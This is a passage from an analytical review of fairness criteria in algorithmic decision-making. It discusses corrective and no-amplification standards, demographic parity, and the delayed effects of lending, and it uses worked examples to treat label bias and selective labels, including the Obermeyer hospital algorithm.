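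The same equation shows that only the "no less" half of base rate tracking causes the conflict. The multiplier is between −1 and 1, so equal error rates cannot make the difference in scores larger than the difference in base rates. For yes-or-no decisions, where f⁺ and f⁻ are the ordinary false positive and false negative rates, equal error rates also keep every ratio between groups within the corresponding ratio in the data, as long as good applicants are at least as likely as bad ones to get a loan. The amplification measured by ε therefore cannot be positive.

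Error-rate parity thus guarantees that disparities stay within those in society, which a single threshold does not. The bank could achieve parity by approving half of the good applicants and a quarter of the bad ones in each group, which means lending to 40 people in A and 37 or 38 in B. But with the scores it has, the bank would have to refuse 15 applicants in A with an 80% chance of repaying and lend to 5 with a 40% chance.

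## What do criteria that correct disparities require, and why?

A bank that meets the no-amplification standard can still lend to one group less often than another. Anyone who thinks injustice caused the groups to repay at different rates will want the bank to do more than avoid widening the gap.

Foulds and colleagues argue that a definition of fairness should ensure that systematic differences between groups are "rectified, rather than codified". They assume that these differences come from structural oppression, so an auditor applying this requirement does not have to show what caused a particular gap.

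### Intersectionality

The requirement comes from intersectionality, a body of thought about how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression combine. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in the 1980s, and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins helped popularize it in the 1990s. Crenshaw observed that the discrimination Black women face is more than the sum of the racism Black men face and the sexism white women face. Kong (2022) recounts in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that Crenshaw also studied domestic violence and found that help designed around white middle-class women did little for women of color, who often could not leave an abusive partner because of poverty, child care, biased employers or a lack of services in their language.

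Foulds and colleagues conclude that a fairness measure for algorithms should protect combinations of traits. They also conclude that group differences in "merit" or "risk" often result from unfair treatment, and so cannot justify further unfair treatment.

Foulds and colleagues' main example is a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades for use in admissions. They cite Verschelden, a writer on higher education, who says that racism, poverty and homophobia reduce students' "cognitive bandwidth". Students who are worrying about money or hiding their sexuality have less attention left for their studies, so they get lower grades than they otherwise would. The model may predict those grades perfectly, but deciding whom to admit is a different task, and Foulds and colleagues see no reason why the most accurate prediction must lead to the fairest decision.

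This objection to the single-threshold standard is stronger than the one based on redlining, where the bank's scores left out information about creditworthy applicants. Better information would have helped those applicants, but it would not help a student whose grades really will be lower.

President Lyndon Johnson made a similar argument in a 1965 speech at Howard University. Foulds and Pan quote a later writer's paraphrase, in which two men run a hundred-yard dash and one has his legs shackled. When the shackled man has gone ten yards and the other fifty, the judges decide that the race is unfair. If they just removed the shackles and let the race continue, he would still be forty yards behind. The paraphrase suggests that it would be more just to let him make up the distance or start the race again.

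Using a single threshold is like removing the runner's shackles, because it gives everyone the same rules from now on. The analogy is persuasive partly because the judges know exactly why the runner is behind and by how much, which an admissions office usually doesn't know about its applicants.

### Two pictures of society

Foulds and colleagues draw the disagreement as causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. For each side, one diagram shows how society works and another shows an ideal world.

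Under the infra-marginality principle, group membership is linked to merit or risk, which affects outcomes such as whether someone gets a loan. In the ideal world, merit alone determines who gets a loan, so lenders don't apply different standards to different groups. The groups may still get loans at different rates because group membership is still linked to merit.

The intersectional diagram adds systems of oppression and each person's potential. Oppression gives people advantages or disadvantages based on their combination of traits, and these affect both their merit and how others treat them. In the ideal world, oppression has no influence and people achieve their potential. Group membership is then unconnected to the outcome, so every group does equally well.

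That conclusion assumes that potential is about the same in every group, as Foulds and colleagues acknowledge. Foulds and Pan defend this assumption by noting that there is little scientific evidence of legitimate biological differences in ability between racial or gender groups. But groups with equal ability can still differ for acceptable reasons, such as age or what their members want to study. The diagrams describe broad schools of thought, and Foulds and colleagues caution that individual works may differ.

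People who agree on the ideal world may still disagree about what a bank should do today. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, warn against judging a policy only by whether it moves some statistic closer to its value in a just society. Opponents of affirmative action have used the same reasoning to argue that institutions should ignore race now because a just society would. Fazelpour and Lipton would start by asking what causes the actual injustice and who is responsible for changing it.

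### Who should make up the difference

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan take up the question of responsibility in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. They distinguish three views of equal opportunity:

- On the narrow view, a decision maker should treat people alike if they are alike now. Nobody has to pay to help disadvantaged groups.
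- On the middle view, a decision maker should discount differences that past injustice caused. The university, employer or bank bears the cost, though it may pass some of it on.
- On the broad view, society should give people of similar ability and ambition similar chances throughout their lives, for example by funding schools equally. Taxpayers bear the cost.

The single-threshold standard fits the narrow view, and corrective criteria usually rely on the middle view. The two views differ partly on timing, which the economist John Roemer describes as a question of when the competition for desirable positions starts. Many people would make allowances for a poor school when judging an 18-year-old college applicant, but not when choosing among executives with 20 years of experience.

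The middle view also suits some institutions better than others. A university can offer summer classes to students from weak schools, and an employer can train people on the job, but a bank has less to offer. *Relative notions of fairness* notes that, taken to its logical conclusion, the middle view could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it, because they could have done so in a world without centuries of oppression.

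### Parity overall and parity within departments

Demographic parity is the simplest corrective criterion. People differ in ability and ambition, which is an obvious objection to it. *Relative notions of fairness* replies that a decision maker can respond to those differences between individuals while assuming that they cancel out between large groups.

Decisions can be unfair even when rates are equal across groups. If a bank discourages a random half of a group from applying, its approval rate for that group does not change. Parity is also compatible with treating everyone badly. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of a judge who denies parole to every prisoner without considering any of their cases.

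Parity is sometimes the wrong goal because a legitimate factor explains the gap. In fall 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men to its graduate programs at a higher rate than women. Yet more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. Equalizing the overall rates could have made departments favor women over similarly qualified men.

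For such cases, Foulds and colleagues recommend parity within each department. Someone must still decide which factors are legitimate. If schools had steered girls away from mathematics, and the less selective departments required it, the choice of department would reflect the effects of sexism, and parity within departments would not correct them. Foulds and Pan acknowledge the general problem, observing that systemic bias is itself a confounding variable.

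They recommend parity only in some cases. If known, legitimate differences explain a gap, they advise threshold tests, and if the harm comes from mistaken predictions, they prefer error-rate parity. They consider parity a good candidate when unfairness probably produced much of the gap, or when a system spreads stereotypes. In their own research, for example, a career-counseling system trained on social media data disproportionately recommended computer science to boys and nursing to girls. No career is the "favorable" outcome in that setting, so no threshold of merit applies.

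### Proposals that go beyond parity

Some critics think equal selection rates correct too little. Kong imagines a graduate program in philosophy with 30 white male applicants and 3 Black female applicants. If it admits a third of each group, it takes ten white men and one Black woman. Kong thinks this reproduces the status quo in a field where, by a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in the United States. The program could instead admit two or all three of the Black women.

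With eleven places, admitting all three women would lower the white men's admission rate from 33% to 27%. The drop is small because so few women applied. For the same reason, the class would still have eight men and three women, and an admissions rule can do little to change who applies.

In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2022) reject the goal of fairness altogether. They argue that fair machine learning research suffers from "algorithmic idealism" because it treats society as a meritocracy with some errors to remove. They want algorithms to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived of them.

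A conference version of *Algorithmic Reparation* applies the idea to a recruiting tool that Amazon developed in 2014. Amazon left gender out of the model, but trained it on ten years of hiring data in which most employees were men. The tool gave lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college or used language more typical of women. A reparative tool would use gender openly. It would raise the scores of women, transgender and non-binary applicants, and might lower scores that reflected stereotypical signs of white masculinity. On this view, if Amazon could not accept such a tool, it should not use machine learning to hire.

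For criminal justice, *Algorithmic Reparation* suggests setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants and adjusting scores to account for heavy policing in poor communities of color. Adjusting the scores corrects a measurement error if arrests overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. A higher threshold instead allows more actual risk, some of which would fall on the defendants' own neighbors.

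The proposal does not specify how large an adjustment should be or when it should end. Under demographic parity, by contrast, the correction is complete when the rates are equal. Davis and Williams have since developed the argument into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), in which they propose repair and redress in place of fairness.

Some proposals of this kind don't reduce accuracy. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes how a model of cancer risk could include demographic variables to make up for past underdiagnosis in minority groups. This would improve the predictions and access to screening, so a supporter of the single-threshold standard could accept it.

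### Lost accuracy

The most common objection to parity is that it makes decisions less accurate. Hardt, the textbook's co-author, wrote in a blog post that any paper adopting demographic parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed", though he added that it might suit some applications.

Foulds and Pan reply that the loss of accuracy is deliberate, because a perfectly accurate classifier reproduces any results of unfair treatment recorded in the data. They add that designers can control the loss. In their own work, they typically search for the fairest model that keeps a set share of the original accuracy, such as 95%.

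Accuracy can understate how much a classifier's predictions worsen, however. When Foulds and colleagues pushed their income classifier toward parity, its accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but its F1 score fell from 0.60 to 0.47. The F1 score combines the share of high earners the classifier finds with the share of its high-income predictions that are correct. High earners are a minority, so missing many of them lowers accuracy only slightly. In the COMPAS data, the F1 score hardly changed.

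The reply also covers two situations that call for different treatment. If a record is wrong, as when a prejudiced manager gives a good employee a poor review, departing from it may improve the decision. If the record is accurate but injustice caused what it shows, the prediction is still correct. A man who cannot repay a loan because discrimination kept his family poor will still default, and someone, possibly the man himself, will bear the loss.

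*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) offers a way to object even to accurate predictions. It compares two policing algorithms that both track crime and both burden some groups more than others. One forecasts crime from historical patterns, and its data are informative only because structural injustice shaped those patterns. The paper suggests that this dependence on injustice helps explain why the forecasts seem more troubling. This objection is more selective than demographic parity because it applies to particular kinds of evidence, not to every gap between groups.

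### Unqualified selections

A bank can satisfy parity by choosing applicants carefully from one group and at random from another. This can happen innocently if the bank has little data about the second group. But Cynthia Dwork and colleagues warned that an institution might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group, so that it could use their failures to justify discriminating against the group later.

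Foulds and Pan answer that parity does not force a bank to choose badly, and that the most profitable way to satisfy it is to take the best applicants from each group. That is a good answer for a bank acting in good faith. But an auditor who sees only approval rates cannot tell careful selection from random selection, so parity needs other checks alongside it.

### Subgroups left out

Rates can be equal across groups defined by a single trait, such as race or gender, but unequal across groups defined by a combination of traits. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering". In their example, a classifier approves all Black men and white women but no Black women or white men. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half of each race and half of each gender.

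The usual remedy is to require parity for the combinations too. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, because gaps in small groups are hard to estimate. Foulds and colleagues object that this neglects minorities. Suppose a system approves 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its approval rate is 35 percentage points below the overall rate, and the weighted gap is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the weighted gap is only about 0.007, although the system treats its members just as badly. Differential fairness, the measure Foulds and colleagues propose, gives the same result in both cases, but it is unreliable when a group has only a few members.

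Other disadvantaged people may not belong to any protected group. The writer who paraphrased Johnson's speech also asked about runners who are only ten or twenty yards behind, such as the children of the white working class. Foulds and Pan respond that enforcing differential fairness improved results for almost every subgroup they examined. But those subgroups do not take social class into account unless someone adds it to the list of traits.

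Kong argues that no list of groups to protect can be satisfactory. Thirty yes-or-no traits produce more than a billion combinations, many of which would contain one or two people or nobody. A list that leaves out some combinations requires choosing which groups deserve protection. Choosing only groups with enough data may exclude people who are scarce in the data because of oppression.

Some groups do not appear in the data at all. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary scholar, on airport scanners whose operators must select "male" or "female". The scanner flags Costanza-Chock's body as suspicious under either setting. Nobody can equalize false alarm rates for nonbinary travelers if the system has no category for them.

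This is part of Kong's broader criticism that researchers such as Foulds and colleagues have adopted a thin version of intersectionality. In her view, the theory is about structures of power, and dividing people into finer groups does not examine those structures. She calls removing statistical bias from an algorithm "weak" fairness, and using algorithms to challenge oppression "strong" fairness. Under strong fairness, for example, a tool that predicts reoffending could help people avoid poverty or addiction instead of helping courts decide whom to jail.

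The criticism is right about Foulds and colleagues' formula, which contains only the rates at which groups receive outcomes. If the rates were the same, the formula would give the same score to a tool that sends people to prison and one that sends them to rehabilitation. But the criticism is a little unfair to Foulds and colleagues, who discuss poverty, incarceration and discrimination at length. An auditor can also calculate the rates in their formula, whereas Kong does not offer a comparable test for strong fairness.

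### When more loans lower credit scores

Corrective criteria may also harm the people they are meant to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues study this possibility in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), using a model of lending in which a loan changes the borrower's credit score.

Let ρ be an applicant's probability of repaying. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by some amount g, and a default lowers it by l. The expected change for a borrower is

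g · ρ − l · (1 − ρ)

People who don't get a loan keep the same score, so a group's average change in score is the sum of its borrowers' expected changes divided by the size of the whole group.

As a bank lends to more of a group, starting with the safest applicants, the group's average score rises to a peak, then falls, and may eventually drop below where it started. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. They assume that a bank loses relatively more from a default than the borrower does, so every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. A bank that only maximizes profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but a bank that has to satisfy parity might.

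An invented example shows both possibilities. Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan helps applicants who are more than 67% likely to repay. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it wants applicants who are more than 80% likely to repay. In group A, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 20% have a 50% chance. In group B, 20% have a 90% chance, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 50% chance.

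| Policy | Lending rate in A | Lending rate in B | Average score change in A | Average score change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 80% | 20% | +42 | +10.5 |
| Parity, if A is twice as large as B | 40% | 40% | +21 | +12 |
| Parity, if A is four times as large as B | 80% | 80% | +42 | −3 |
| Separate thresholds of 80% for A and 70% for B | 80% | 40% | +42 | +12 |

The size of the groups matters because the bank chooses the most profitable lending rate it can apply to both. When A is four times as large as B, the bank would lose more money by cutting back on good loans in A than by making bad loans in B, so it lends to 80% of both groups. Two-thirds of the people in B who have a 50% chance of repaying then get loans, and their defaults lower B's average score. When A is only twice as large, the bank lends to 40% of both groups, and parity raises B's scores as much as any lending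 policy could.

Liu and colleagues prove that equalizing false negative rates can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. When that group is very unequal internally, a bank that equalizes these rates can make fewer loans to it than it would under a single threshold. Neither criterion is better in every population. Simulations using American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, but they tested assumed effects of lending, not an actual bank's policy.

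The case for parity is stronger if the bank has underestimated group B's chance of repaying. If the people it rates at 50% really have a 70% chance, the same loans that lowered B's average score by 3 points would instead raise it by 15. Liu and colleagues conclude that lenders should consider the risk of such errors when deciding whether to adopt a fairness criterion.

They also propose an alternative, in which the bank gives up a limited amount of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's scores as much as possible. In the example, the bank would use the separate thresholds in the last row, lending to everyone in B who is likely to benefit without refusing good applicants in A. This policy is corrective, but it satisfies neither parity nor the single-threshold standard. It also requires the bank to know how loans affect borrowers.

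A criterion can raise a group's scores without reducing the gap between groups, so the results do not justify the single threshold. Under it, B's average score rises by 10.5 points and A's by 42, so the gap grows by 31.5 points. Parity widens the gap by only 9 points when A is twice as large, but by 45 when A is four times as large.

### Repeated decisions

Liu and colleagues follow a single round of lending, but institutions make decisions year after year. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models repeated selection, as in college admissions, and finds that lasting gaps can appear even when the groups start out equal and selection is fair and based on merit. A gap can arise by chance, and if belonging to a successful group also brings advantages, such as useful contacts, the gap quickly becomes persistent and can in the worst case shut one group out.

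This supports the case for correction. The argument from oppression depends on a history of wrongdoing, but in this model a gap can arise without any. Adding college places may help by preventing a small elite from forming.

Requiring parity in every round is not reliable either. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) summarizes research showing that it may fail to produce fairness over the whole period, or even harm the disadvantaged group. Using a simplified model, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) finds that a fairness requirement can cause the decision maker large losses in the short term, even when the groups are nearly identical. It also finds that simple policies of investing in people can eliminate the disparities in the long term with little loss.

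Changing the population can also remove conflicts between fairness criteria. For example, if groups have the same base rate, a perfectly calibrated score no longer has to produce unequal error rates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) proves that a policymaker who can steer people's outcomes can sometimes make those outcomes equal between groups and satisfy several criteria at once. The paper presents this as a reason to take reparative proposals seriously. The result fails when the policymaker has too little control over how to equalize the base rates, and a single bank or university may have very little.

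An institution that wants to reduce a gap over time also has to measure it, but a bank, for example, sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) trains a second model to predict the missing outcomes. In partly simulated environments, its method was nearly as fair over the long term as a decision maker who knew the true disparity.

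## Which disparities are real if the data are biased?

If a bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, its records may misstate the gap in repayment between groups. Both versions of the infra-marginality principle rely on such records. An auditor applying the no-amplification standard usually needs them to estimate society's disparities, and a designer applying the single-threshold standard needs them to estimate risk scores.

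### Errors of measurement and unjust causes

A model's label is the recorded outcome that it learns to predict. Label bias occurs when the error in the label differs between groups. For example, a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records contain only arrests. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) cites evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime.

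Suppose that 20% of each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other. The records then show reoffending rates of 15% and 10%. An algorithm that flags 15% and 10% of the groups seems to add nothing to society's disparity, although the groups actually reoffend at the same rate. A single threshold also creates a double standard, even if the scores predict arrests accurately and everyone faces the same cutoff. If the court detains anyone with at least a 20% chance of arrest, it detains people in the first group whose real chance of reoffending is at least about 27%, but people in the second group only if their chance is at least 40%.

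Sometimes the outcome is missing instead of wrong. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, and a court learns whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if a judge grants bail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The bank in the first table above lends to applicants with high scores, and 90% of its borrowers in group A and 80% in group B repay. An auditor who looked only at borrowers would find a repayment gap of 10 percentage points, when the gap among all applicants is 20. But the auditor would also find that group B defaults at 2 times the rate of group A, when the ratio among all applicants is 1.5. Selective labels can therefore make the same disparity look smaller or larger, depending on how the auditor measures it.

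A label can also accurately record a difference that has unjust causes. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, imagines a company that uses an algorithm to predict which employees will contribute most to profits, and promotes them. The algorithm predicts that one Black employee is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that another is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, so both may be less available outside regular hours. The company promotes their white colleagues. An economist finds no bias, because the algorithm is maximizing profits as intended. Kasy objects that this definition of bias reflects the company's interests, and would instead ask how the promotions affect the employees' welfare.

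Label bias and selective labels are measurement errors. Arrest records can be wrong about whether a defendant reoffended, and the bank's records don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Better data would bring the recorded gap closer to the real one. But perfect data on the company's employees would show the same gap in their expected contributions to profits. Someone who objects to that gap needs an argument about responsibility for its causes, such as those given above for corrective criteria.

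The information that goes into a prediction can be wrong too. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years, which puts women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, the faulty information is family history of disease, which medical records underreport for Black patients. A model that ignored race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66% of the half of participants that model ranked as riskier, and 74% when the model included race.

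### A hospital program that predicted costs

The best-known case of label bias comes from health care. Many American health systems have programs that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments, and use commercial algorithms to find these patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

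The algorithm did not use race, and the cutoffs were the same for everyone. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of predicted risk, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The hospital met the single-threshold standard when judged by costs.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The scores did not reflect this because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can still make it hard to get to a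 doctor. They also mention distrust of the health care system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a program without this bias. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm can only predict, and never replaced a healthier Black patient with a sicker white one.

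A more realistic comparison comes from models trained on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted costs, and 26.7% under one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer did more. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both costs and health. The new version reduced the bias by 86% on one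 measure, though NIHCM, a health care research foundation, puts the figure at 84%.

Demographic parity would have made matters worse, as in the similar hospital program described above. It would have cut the proportion of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black from almost 18% to about 12%, their share of the sample. The hospital needed a better label, which would have led it to select Black patients at an even higher rate relative to white patients.

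### Two assumptions about data

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records, but often there is no better measure to check a label against, so people have to make assumptions about the label. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two such assumptions. It distinguishes the construct, the quality a decision maker cares about, from the observations that stand in for it. A college might care about an applicant's potential but can observe only grades and test scores.

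The first assumption, "what you see is what you get," is that differences between people in the data closely match the real differences between them. A college that makes this assumption can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly.

The alternative assumption, "we're all equal", is that the construct has nearly the same distribution in every group. A large gap in the data must then come from how the college measures applicants. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students. They prove that if the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar decisions overall does not discriminate. If the groups are not equal, the same rule discriminates against the group that would do better.

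Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". The groups may really differ, but the college should treat them as equal because the differences come from things applicants could not control, such as the quality of their neighborhood schools. They use a single axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but different evidence bears on each. A better test could refute the claim about measurement by showing that two groups are not equally prepared for college. It could not refute the claim that a college should disregard differences caused by bad schools, because that claim is about the injustice of the causes.

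Both assumptions about the data can also be false at once. In the hospital, costs did not reflect health, and the groups were not equally healthy. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 1.2.

### What a ban on amplification requires

Yeom and Tschantz use these assumptions to work out which fairness criterion follows from a ban on amplifying disparities. They say that a system amplifies a disparity if

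|P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)| > |P(qualified | A) − P(qualified | B)|

where "qualified" refers to the construct, so an applicant can be qualified even if the data suggest otherwise. This is a no-amplification standard with the real disparity as its baseline. The ε-based measure of Foulds and colleagues takes its baseline from the data, and compares ratios instead of differences.

For Yeom and Tschantz, an assumption supports a criterion if every system that meets the criterion avoids amplification and a perfectly accurate system would meet it. If the groups are equal, the right side of the inequality is zero, so any gap in approval rates is amplification and only demographic parity avoids it. Anyone who applies this standard and believes the groups are equal must therefore require equal approval rates, even though the standard allows real disparities.

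If the data are accurate, the same test supports equalized odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates. As shown above, equal error rates cannot make the gap in decisions larger than the gap in outcomes. A perfect predictor also has equal error rates, because it makes no errors.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, instead pairs the assumption that the data are accurate with calibration, which allows groups to have different outcomes to the extent that their base rates differ. Yeom and Tschantz reply that calibration does not prevent amplification once someone applies a threshold, as in the lending example above, and they show that amplification can occur even when the groups have equal base rates. This is much the same disagreement as the one between the single-threshold and no-amplification standards, and assuming that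 the data are accurate does not settle it.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true, so they propose a scale between them. Let α be the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. A system passes their test if

gap in approvals ≤ α · gap in the data

Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity, and setting it to 1 permits the whole recorded gap. Suppose the recorded repayment rates are 60% for one group and 50% for another. A bank that thinks half of this difference is real can let its approval rates differ by up to 5 percentage points.

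An α that is too high lets the bank pass the test while amplifying the real disparity. If α is too low, the test limits accuracy, as demographic parity does when base rates really differ.

The scale stops at 1, so it cannot represent data that understate a gap. The bank with selective labels recorded a 10-point gap in repayment when the real gap was 20 points, which would make α equal to 2. The test also cannot determine α, which has to come from other evidence about how the data misrepresent the groups.

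Yeom and Tschantz do not think avoiding amplification is enough to make a system fair. If half of each group is qualified, a system could approve all the qualified people in one group and all the unqualified people in the other without amplifying a disparity. They also accept that it may be fair to amplify a disparity in favor of an oppressed group to correct a historical wrong.

### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

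If the training data are biased, a classifier's accuracy on those data is a poor guide to its accuracy in reality. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness requirement, which people usually expect to reduce accuracy, can then lead to the most accurate classifier, even though the training data never reveal the true outcomes.

The model has an advantaged group, A, whose data are accurate, and a disadvantaged group, B. The best possible classifier approves the same share of each group and has the same probability of error, η, for everyone, so the groups have equal base rates. In B's data, some people with good outcomes are missing or mislabeled.

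Suppose a lender has data on 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group looks promising. In reality, 80% of the promising people and 20% of the others repay, but the lender's records list half of B's repayers as defaulters. Among B's 100 promising people, the records list 40 as repayers and 60 as defaulters. The classifier that best fits the records therefore refuses everyone in B.

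Blum and Stangl's remedy is equal opportunity, which requires groups to have equal false negative rates. Under this requirement, a lender that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A. Compared with approving the promising half of each group, refusing everyone would avoid 20 errors in B but add 120 in A, according to the faulty records. The lender therefore does better by approving the promising half of each group, which is also the most accurate policy in reality. This policy meets the requirement even on the faulty records, where it approves 80% of the recorded repayers in each group, because the mislabeling affects promising and unpromising repayers equally.

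In general, let r be B's share of the population and ν the share of B's good outcomes that have the wrong label. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's good and bad cases that remain in the data. Equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first condition ensures that refusing everyone does not look better than using the best classifier, and the second ensures the same for approving everyone. Both hold for almost any severity of bias if B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%. The large, accurately labeled group keeps the classifier from fitting the errors in the small one.

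Other criteria are less reliable. Equalized odds would rule out the best classifier in the example, because B's mislabeled repayers look like false positives, so its false positive rate on the faulty records is 20% in A and 40% in B. Demographic parity fails if good cases are missing from B's data, since the best classifier then approves a smaller share of the people recorded in B than in A. Wrong labels alone do not change who is in the data, so the best classifier still approves half of each group in the example, and parity recovers it under the same conditions as equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl write that parity fails in this case too, but this is incorrect in their model.

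The result is limited mainly by its assumption of equal base rates. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings, citing evidence that certain crimes are about equally common in different groups even though arrest rates differ greatly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any set of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier is robust and already fair on the true data. A fairness requirement can therefore recover the most accurate classifier only if that classifier meets the requirement on the true data.

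It often won't if base rates differ. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains why, using a model in which every label is accurate. Let μ be a group's average ability and γ the share of the variation in ability that a lender's scores capture. A person with ability a then has an expected score of

(1 − γ)μ + γa

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the groups' averages are 60 and 40. Two people with an ability of 70 have expected scores of 65 and 55, because uncertainty pulls each score toward the group's average. With a shared threshold, creditworthy people in the second group are more likely to be refused. Unequal false negative rates are therefore weak evidence of label bias, and equalizing them could move the lender away from the most accurate classifier. Reich suggests collecting more information about people in the group with the lower average, which she calls "affirmative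 information".

### Recent work on biased labels

Collecting more data on a disadvantaged group can do its members more harm than good if the new labels are biased. In experiments on several datasets, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that having few examples of such a group had no clear effect on fairness by itself. Biased labels consistently made models worse for the group, and even a small proportion of wrong labels could do so.

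Leaving the protected trait out of the data does not solve the problem either. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then biased them by adding up to 2.5 points to men's scores and subtracting as much from women's. They trained models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text of each application. They had left out gender, but a model could identify it from the embeddings almost perfectly.

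Comparing a model's predictions for a male and a female version of each application showed how much bias the model had learned. A bias of b in the labels increases the difference between the two predictions by about 2b × 0.91. A bias of one point therefore gives the male version an extra advantage of about 1.8 points, almost the full two-point gap in the labels.

The models also showed some bias when the labels had none, rating male versions about 0.6 points lower. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications correlated with gender, so the models used gender as a substitute. They think this could also explain why Amazon's recruiting tool penalized women, which most people attribute to biased hiring data. A disparity in a model's predictions may therefore come from missing information even when it looks like label bias.

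To address this, Isley and colleagues replace the embeddings with hundreds of criteria chosen by experts, such as relevant coursework and work experience. A language model scores each application on these criteria, and the admissions model uses only those scores. This method reduced disparities and selected better-qualified classes. Demographic parity would also remove the bias, but they warn that it can penalize qualified applicants. Their experiment is a favorable test in one respect, because they added the bias themselves and knew the unbiased scores.

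### When outcomes are missing

With selective labels, there may be no recorded outcome to correct. In the bank example, 50 of 100 applicants in A get loans and 45 of them repay, while 20 of 100 in B do and 16 repay. If we assume nothing about the applicants the bank refused, A's base rate could be anywhere from 45% to 95% and B's anywhere from 16% to 96%, so an auditor could not determine which group would repay more often.

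In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that an auditor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion even when outcomes are missing. They measure fairness by the gap in selection rates, which does not depend on the missing outcomes. In some cases they can construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and whose gap is no larger, whatever the missing outcomes are. This can show that an existing algorithm is needlessly inaccurate or unfair, but it does not provide the baseline that the no-amplification standard requires.

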